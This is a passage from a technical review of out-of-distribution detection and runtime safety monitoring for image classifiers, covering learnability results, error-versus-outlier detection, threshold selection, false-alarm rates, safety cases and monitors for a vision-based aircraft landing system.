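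Most medical classifiers also train on one kind of image, so the collapse may contribute to their failures. But it does not explain the surgical robots mistaken for graspers, because the classifier's features still contained enough information for the Mahalanobis score to detect the robots.

### Do larger models, combined scores or ensembles help?

Pretraining on more varied images should make a network learn more of the features that reveal outliers, and Li and colleagues' results support this. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit's FPR@95 was 80.4% for a ResNet-50 and 44.8% for the largest DINOv2 network. Across 54 networks, those that classified ImageNet more accurately generally detected outliers better.

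But the oracle still had an error of more than five points on the largest DINOv2 network, and the best of six ordinary scores did worse than the oracle on every network tested. Some of the improvement with scale may also come from exposure to the outliers during pretraining, since networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD, detected them much better than other networks of similar accuracy. Scaling up has not yet removed the errors, though these results do not rule out that it could.

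Combining output-based and distance-based scores helps only if the two make different mistakes. Li and colleagues tested this by adding MSP to the Mahalanobis score, after putting both on a common scale. The sum improved detection of textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM did not consistently beat MSP or the Mahalanobis score either. When an outlier has the same features as a known class, it also has the same logits, so no combination of these scores can separate it from that class.

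Ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, address a different weakness. If two networks both give a photograph probabilities of (0.5, 0.5), they agree that it is ambiguous. If one gives (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the average is the same, but the networks disagree. The total uncertainty can be split accordingly:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement

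Disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about which model is right given limited data. In principle, disagreement can distinguish an ambiguous but familiar image from an unfamiliar one.

Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited ID data, the model would be certain of its weights and disagreement would vanish, but outliers would still exist. To illustrate this, they fitted a last layer to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and used a standard approximation to represent uncertainty about its weights. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached that of a single model.

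This experiment provides little evidence about ensembles of separately trained networks, which Li and colleagues did not test. In their set-up, the features are fixed and enough data determines the weights of the last layer. Whole networks are much more flexible, and two of them can make the same predictions on every ID input but different predictions on outliers. Ensembles may fail for the same reason, but this is a conjecture.

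### Why modelling the inputs does not settle the matter

A generative model estimates p(x), the density of the ID inputs. This density alone does not determine how likely x is to be an outlier, because that probability depends on the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x), and p(x | OOD) is unknown.

Li and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and outliers follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A model that matches the ID distribution exactly flags numbers far from 0 in either direction and reaches an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model, with its mean far to the left, in effect treats larger numbers as more likely to be outliers and reaches 92.1%. It does better only because the outlier distribution is centered to the right of the ID distribution. A developer who did not know that would have no reason to prefer the wrong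 model.

A density also depends on how the data is recorded. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, every value has the same density. Recording x² instead gives a density of 5 at x = 0.1 and about 0.56 at x = 0.9, so the larger value now looks rarer. The ratio of two distributions' densities at the same point would not change, because recording x² multiplies both by the same factor.

In theory and in practice, an accurate density model need not be the best detector. Li and colleagues took the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score and gradually replaced its covariance matrix with one that treats all directions equally. As they did so, the model fitted ImageNet features less well but detected ImageNet-OOD better. They also tested a diffusion model, a type of image generator, trained on ImageNet. It did reasonably well on iNaturalist's plants but failed badly on textures, which it could often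 reconstruct accurately from noisy versions despite never having trained on them.

### When can detection be learned?

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask more generally whether a method can learn detection from ID examples alone. They call detection learnable if the method's error approaches the lowest its type of model can achieve as the number of examples grows, whichever permitted outlier distribution it is tested on.

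"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves that no algorithm trained only on in-distribution (ID) data can be guaranteed to approach the best possible detector if any outlier distribution is allowed. One reason is that ID inputs and outliers can overlap. Suppose a blurred image could show either a known or an unknown object. The best detector accepts the image if unknown objects are rare and flags it if they are common. The training data contain no outliers, so they can't be used to estimate how common unknown objects are.

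OOD detection can be impossible to learn even when ID and OOD inputs don't overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this in a second impossibility result, which covers a broad group of models with limited flexibility. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends the result to models of any flexibility, and to methods that may use as many examples as they need for each distribution. Roughly, the outliers could all sit at a single point that no ID input occupies, in one of the gaps between the training examples. A detector that accepts inputs in the gaps may miss every outlier, while one that flags them may reject most new ID inputs.

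Detection becomes possible under certain restrictions:

- There is a minimum distance between ID inputs and outliers, and the ID inputs lie within a bounded region. A detector can then accept everything within that distance of a training example.
- The density of either group changes smoothly, again with no overlap and within a bounded region. Few outliers can then lie very close to ID inputs.
- There are only finitely many possible inputs, no overlap, and a model flexible enough to represent almost any division of them.

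Garov and Chaudhuri show that if the ID region has no known bound, the first two restrictions still allow a method to succeed eventually, but no one can say in advance how many examples it will need.

Digital images satisfy the third restriction, but the number of possible CIFAR-sized images has more than 7,000 digits, so no training set could cover a meaningful share of them. The first restriction can be almost as demanding. Covering a ten-dimensional cube with cells a tenth as wide takes ten billion cells, and a ResNet-50's feature space has 2,048 dimensions. These theorems show when detection is possible with enough data, but they don't guarantee that a practical amount is enough.

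Fang and colleagues conclude that far-OOD detection is learnable with suitable models, while near-OOD detection may not be, because some near-OOD tasks probably involve overlap. They leave open which near-OOD tasks can be solved. In their extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues prove similar impossibility results for AUROC, so choosing a measure that needs no threshold does not avoid the problem. They advise against expecting any one detector to work everywhere.

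A detector can do well on benchmarks despite the theorems, because benchmarks test a few chosen outlier sets instead of every possible one. Under the theorems, a distance-based score needs a gap between ID inputs and outliers in the space where it measures distance. Photographs of cats and dogs differ in their pixels, but there are far too many possible photographs to cover. A network's features make the space more manageable, but training can remove the gap, as it did in the classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks.

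## Can such a detector serve as a safety monitor?

A safety monitor has to stop wrong predictions before they do harm. An OOD detector flags unfamiliar inputs, so it works as a safety monitor only if the classifier tends to get those inputs wrong. The classifier is always wrong on inputs from unknown classes, because none of the classes it can choose from is correct. But it can also correctly classify an unusual photograph of a known class, or misclassify an ordinary one.

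### Catching errors instead of outliers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, propose judging monitors by the errors they catch. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly, and they call the task of flagging all other inputs "out-of-model-scope detection". Retraining the network changes its scope, and therefore what a perfect monitor would flag, even if the training data stays the same.

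Detecting out-of-distribution inputs is different from detecting errors, as a CIFAR-10 network tested on brightened images illustrates. The network classified 93.7% of the original test images correctly, 80.4% at twice the brightness, 55.2% at three times and 37.9% at four times. A detector that accepted every original image and flagged every image at twice the brightness would miss all the errors on the originals and, on the brightened images, discard about four correct predictions for each error it caught.

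To find out how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues paired each of three ID datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers) with nine outlier sets. Three sets contained unknown classes, three contained altered ID images, and three contained adversarial attacks. With two types of network, this gave 54 scenarios. They then used the true labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector, which flags every outlier and no ID image.

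With unknown classes, the perfect detector caught less than 93% of the network's errors in the median scenario. It caught a smaller share with altered images and adversarial attacks, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

All the missed errors were on ID images, so these percentages depend on how many outliers the test contains. Suppose a network classifies 10,000 ID images with 93% accuracy and also receives 10,000 images of unknown classes. It makes 700 errors on the ID images and 10,000 on the outliers, so a perfect OOD detector catches 93.5% of the errors. With only 100 outliers, the detector would catch 100 of 800 errors, or 12.5%. Outliers are probably much rarer in most working systems than in these tests, so OOD detection alone would catch a much smaller share of the errors.

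Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, and the ranking depended on whether the aim was to catch the network's errors or to catch outliers. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training images and flags anything outside them, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at catching outliers. Fitting the boxes only to training images that the network classified correctly raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of flags that were justified stayed at 68%.

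### MSP as an error detector

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, tested scores from several research fields that all aim to catch a classifier's failures but rarely compare their methods. They measured performance by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). To compute it, one accepts predictions one at a time, from most to least confident, and averages the error rates among those accepted so far at each step, so a lower AURC is better.

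Suppose a classifier makes four predictions and only the third most confident is wrong. The shares of errors among the one, two, three and four most confident predictions are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4. Their average, 14.6%, is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). If the wrong prediction had been the least confident, the shares would be 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the AURC would be 6.3%.

Unlike AUROC, AURC also improves when the classifier makes fewer errors. ConfidNet trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the correct class, while Monte Carlo dropout averages 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet was better at separating right from wrong predictions, but dropout also made the classifier more accurate and had the lower, and therefore better, AURC (6.7% against 7.3%).

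Jaeger and colleagues used six image datasets and many kinds of shift. The table gives AURCs for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100.

| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| New subclasses of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Unknown classes: CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| Unknown classes: Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
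| Unknown classes: house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

MSP did better than the Mahalanobis score whenever the correct label was one of the classifier's known classes, but worse on two of the three sets of unknown classes. In the tests on unknown classes, Jaeger and colleagues excluded the classifier's mistakes on known classes, which helps scores that detect only outliers.

No method consistently beat the softmax baselines across all the datasets. The maximum logit and the Mahalanobis score did best mainly on unknown classes that looked very different from the training data.

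The same pattern appeared on tissue slides. Under a shift that kept the labels, MSP had an AURC of 6.3% and the Mahalanobis score had one of 9.5%, although the Mahalanobis score was slightly better than MSP at recognising slides from a new scanner in OpenMIBOOD's tests. A score that is better at detecting a change in the slides can therefore be worse at finding the ones that the classifier gets wrong.

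Earlier comparisons may have underrated maximum softmax probability (MSP) because of rounding. In a two-class network, logit gaps of 20 and 25 give top probabilities that fall short of 1 by about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 1 × 10⁻¹¹. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds both to exactly 1, so the two scores tie. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised MSP's AUROC for detecting errors from 85.9% to 94.9%. Jaeger and colleagues recommend either using 64-bit arithmetic or dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax.

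Later work mostly agrees. In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), MSP had the best AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions on both networks tested, a VGG16 and a ViT-B/16. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier evaluations and concludes that elaborate methods rarely beat simple baselines at this task.

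*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) reports that ReAct and ViM detect outliers well but do worse at judging whether predictions on ID images are correct. The drop was largest for ViM, probably because its residual does not depend on the class. In *VOLTA*, Ray and Srivastava (2026) describe work by Xia and Bouganis that found the same trade-off in many scores that beat MSP at OOD detection.

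A system could therefore use MSP to judge predictions on ID inputs and a separate score to detect outliers, flagging an input if either score crosses its threshold. However, two scores that each flag 5% of ID inputs can together flag up to 10%.

### Why unknown classes still need a detector

Guérin and colleagues accept that every flag on an unknown class prevents an error, so their objection is much weaker for unknown classes than for altered images. On unknown classes, a detector is most useful when the classifier is confidently wrong, as with the knee X-rays labelled as lung disease, because MSP then gives little warning.

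Arguably, a monitor should also reject some inputs that the classifier would get right. Hodge and colleagues point out that the evidence for a system's safety covers only the conditions its engineers planned for. The system may work well outside those conditions, but nobody can guarantee it. Also, nobody knows whether a prediction is correct until someone checks it, which may be too late.

This argument does not justify flagging every unusual detail. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should still work under a black ceiling, because the colour has no bearing on the task, but a neural network is often very uncertain there. A larger shift also does not always do more damage. In the CT study of cancer patients, the detectability of a change in scan settings was only weakly related to the model's loss of accuracy.

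### Choosing a threshold without future outliers

Setting the usual 95% threshold requires only ID images held out from training. With 1,000 of them, the false-alarm rate on similar images should be about 5%, give or take 1.4 percentage points.

Setting the detector's threshold to flag 5% of held-out in-distribution images controls false alarms but leaves the number of missed outliers unknown. The false-alarm rate also stays near 5% only while new inputs resemble those images, so a new scanner could raise it.

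Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested whether sample outliers lead to better thresholds. They used the same three ID datasets and nine kinds of threat per dataset as Guérin and colleagues, with four scores: MSP, energy, Mahalanobis and Outside-the-Box. A flag counted as correct if the prediction was wrong. ID images alone can therefore guide the choice of threshold, because the classifier gets some of them wrong. Dang and colleagues compared thresholds chosen on four sets of data:

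- ID images only
- ID images and examples of the threat used in the test
- ID images and examples of the eight other threats
- ID images and examples of all nine threats

The experiments first used the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught (recall) with the share of flags that are justified (precision). In 116 of 864 experiments, this produced a monitor that rejected every prediction. If 90% of the predictions used to choose the threshold are wrong, rejecting them all gives a precision of 90%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 94.7%. A useful monitor that catches 80% of errors and accepts 90% of correct predictions has an F1 of only 88.3%.

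One remedy was to add copies of the rarer group until the groups were about equal in size. Another was to score monitors by the g-mean, the square root of the product of the share of errors caught and the share of correct predictions accepted. The g-mean is 84.9% for the useful monitor and 0 for the one that rejects everything.

Examples of the actual threat gave the best thresholds. Adding examples of the other threats made the thresholds worse, and including the actual threat then no longer helped. When the threat was unknown, ID images with the g-mean worked best. Dang and colleagues suggest that unrelated threats spread the scores of both correct and wrong predictions too widely. They conclude that earlier tests may overstate how well monitors perform, because a developer can rarely collect examples of an unforeseen threat.

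Choosing the threshold by g-mean caught more errors than the 95% rule but also rejected more correct predictions. It scored higher on both F1 and g-mean. However, g-mean gives equal weight to catching errors and accepting correct predictions, however rare errors are, so this rule is not better for every system. A monitor that accepts 95% of correct predictions and catches 40% of errors has a g-mean of 61.6%. Lowering the threshold so that it accepts 80% and catches 70% raises the g-mean to 74.8% but quadruples the false alarms.

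A developer could also hold back some known classes and use them as stand-in outliers, as Mondal and colleagues did to tune other settings. The held-back classes would give a rough estimate of how many near-OOD inputs the threshold misses.

### When outliers are rare

Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are outliers. Its detector accepts 95% of ID inputs and misses 60% of outliers, slightly fewer than MSP missed on average in Li and colleagues' ImageNet tests. The detector correctly flags 40 outliers but also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ID inputs, so only 0.8% of its 5,035 alarms are true. At these rates, staff at a hospital that takes 200 X-rays a day would check about ten false alarms a day and see a true one every 12 or 13 days.

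The table shows how this changes with a better detector or more outliers.

| Outliers per 100,000 inputs | ID inputs flagged | Outliers missed | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 60% | 4,995 | 40 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 5% | 10% | 4,995 | 90 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 5% | 0% | 4,995 | 100 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 60% | 100 | 40 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 60% | 4,950 | 400 | 7.5% |
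| 10,000 | 5% | 60% | 4,500 | 4,000 | 47% |

Catching every outlier raises the share of true alarms only to 2%, because the false alarms stay the same. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% has a much larger effect. In general, if a share π of inputs are outliers, the detector catches a share r of them, and it flags a share a of ID inputs, then

share of alarms that are true = πr / (πr + (1 − π)a)

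For half the alarms to be true with 100 outliers, the detector in the first row would have to flag only 0.04% of ID inputs and still catch 40% of outliers. FPR@95 doesn't measure performance at such a strict threshold, where a real detector would usually miss more outliers.

Some of the 4,995 false alarms may still be useful, because they may flag ID inputs that the classifier mislabels. If the classifier mislabels 5% of ID inputs, it makes 4,995 errors on them, about 50 for every outlier. If three in ten of the ID inputs flagged by MSP were misclassified, about 1,500 of the alarms that an OOD benchmark counts as false would have flagged an error.

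Whether 125 false alarms for each true one is acceptable depends on what follows an alarm. A radiographer can check in seconds whether a flagged image shows a knee, but a car can't brake 125 times for each real obstacle. If its camera took 30 images a second, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 1.5 false alarms a second on average. Requiring several flagged images in a row before an alarm would help less than one might expect, because consecutive images are similar and tend to cause the same false alarm. Hodge and colleagues consider missed outliers the more important error in safety-critical systems, but warn that too many false alarms slow the system down and make operators distrust it.

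### What a safety argument needs

Engineers usually use a safety case, a structured argument supported by documented evidence, to show that a system is safe enough. Hodge and colleagues warn against treating a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. A monitor that works 99% of the time can still allow serious accidents, and the harm depends on what the rest of the system does with a wrong output.

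The argument starts from a stated operating domain, which sets limits on conditions such as rainfall or wind speed. Hodge and colleagues distinguish inputs outside this domain from two kinds of gap inside it. A European sign recogniser might fail on a rare local sign because too few training images show it. It might also fail on a well-represented sign because of how the engineers configured the training. Engineers can fill the first gap by collecting more images, but the second requires a change to the model or its training.

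The detector also needs measurable requirements. Hodge and colleagues recommend specifying a false-alarm rate at a given detection rate instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". The size of the test set limits how low a miss rate engineers can claim. If a detector misses none of n independent test outliers, they can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 3/n. Detecting all 5,879 NINCO images would therefore support a claimed miss rate below about 0.05%, but only for outliers drawn in the same way.

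Such detectors are far from meeting the strictest safety targets, such as those in aviation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) cites a target for large passenger aircraft of at most one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. An image benchmark alone could not establish that a system meets this target, so the safety argument also has to rely on other sensors and on the fallback.

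Engineers have to test the fallback together with the detector. Handing over to a person works only if that person has enough time to understand the situation and act. The detector's speed matters too, but Hodge and colleagues found that few papers report running times and even fewer consider the worst case. In one design they describe for learned controllers, the system predicts what could happen over the next few moments and switches to a separate safety controller if it finds a danger.

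After deployment, engineers can use the rate of alarms to detect a change even when they can't tell which individual inputs are outliers. A hospital that processes 6,000 X-rays a month with a 5% false-alarm rate should expect about 300 alarms, usually give or take 35. If it gets 400, something has probably changed. Hodge and colleagues describe control charts that track image statistics in this way. They also stress that monitors should look for both sudden changes, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse, and slow ones, such as crops growing around a farm robot. If engineers retrain the classifier in response, they also have to review the detector and the safety case.

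### Three monitors for aircraft landing

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested several of these ideas together on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained a small YOLOv5 detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a wrong box. The system used three monitors in sequence:

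1. An operating-domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and angle using data from other sensors. For example, the aircraft must be within three nautical miles and roll by no more than 10 degrees.
2. An OOD monitor compares the image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and amount of edges with those of the training images.
3. A model-scope monitor checks whether the network's outputs fall within boxes drawn around its outputs for correct detections.

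Dario and colleagues reserve the term "OOD monitor" for methods that examine only the input. They would class MSP, energy and the Mahalanobis score as model-scope monitors because these use the network's outputs or features.

In the next table, the first three columns of figures are shares of all test images. The last column follows from them.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
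|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half the errors but rejected 40.8% of all images. The error rate was 17.7% among the images they accepted, compared with 20.2% among all images. Of the images the OOD monitor rejected on its own, 21% were errors, so it did hardly better than rejecting the same number at random. The model-scope monitor was more selective, as 38% of the images it rejected were errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

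The OOD monitor's limits may also have transferred poorly to new runways. Dario and colleagues set them using only the training images, cutting off the extremes of each property, and give 1% as an example. Cutting off 1% at each end of four properties would exclude at most about 8% of training images, but the monitor rejected 19.1% of the test images. Part of the difference may come from test images taken outside the operating domain, since the team had removed such images from the training data.

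The OOD monitor did much better when Dario and colleagues corrupted the images. With the strongest random noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the OOD monitor rejected every one. The model-scope monitor caught only about one in 17 of those errors. With the strongest fog, the OOD monitor rejected 94.7% of images even though the network was wrong on only 29.3%. With medium frosted blur, the OOD monitor caught fewer than one in six errors. Simple image statistics can therefore be a good check for a failing camera, but they poorly predict whether the network will classify a particular image correctly.

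According to Valentin and colleagues, machine-learning guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, also calls for monitoring three things during operation: the model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. EASA defines the operating domain by the conditions a machine-learning component is designed for, such as environment, region and time of day.

Valentin and colleagues built a monitor for the internal representation. They trained a vision transformer to locate the corners of a runway and broke its features down into 512 recurring patterns. They counted a pattern as relevant to the task if it appeared about equally often in images from four different sources, because it was unlikely to reflect the style of any one source. The monitor is a simple classifier that checks whether enough useful patterns are present. It used 34 of the 512, and 78% of those had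 been labelled as relevant. Valentin and colleagues also call this out-of-model-scope detection, but they define it by the features the network has found rather than by whether its answer is correct, as Guérin and colleagues do.

The monitor had an AUROC of 96% at separating images that contained the runway from crops that left out all four of its corners. A missing runway is an easy case, and the test does not measure whether the monitor can predict poor results when the runway is visible. On ordinary test images, half the predictions had an average error of more than 1.9 pixels. Valentin and colleagues warn that, on a typical approach, an error of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres.
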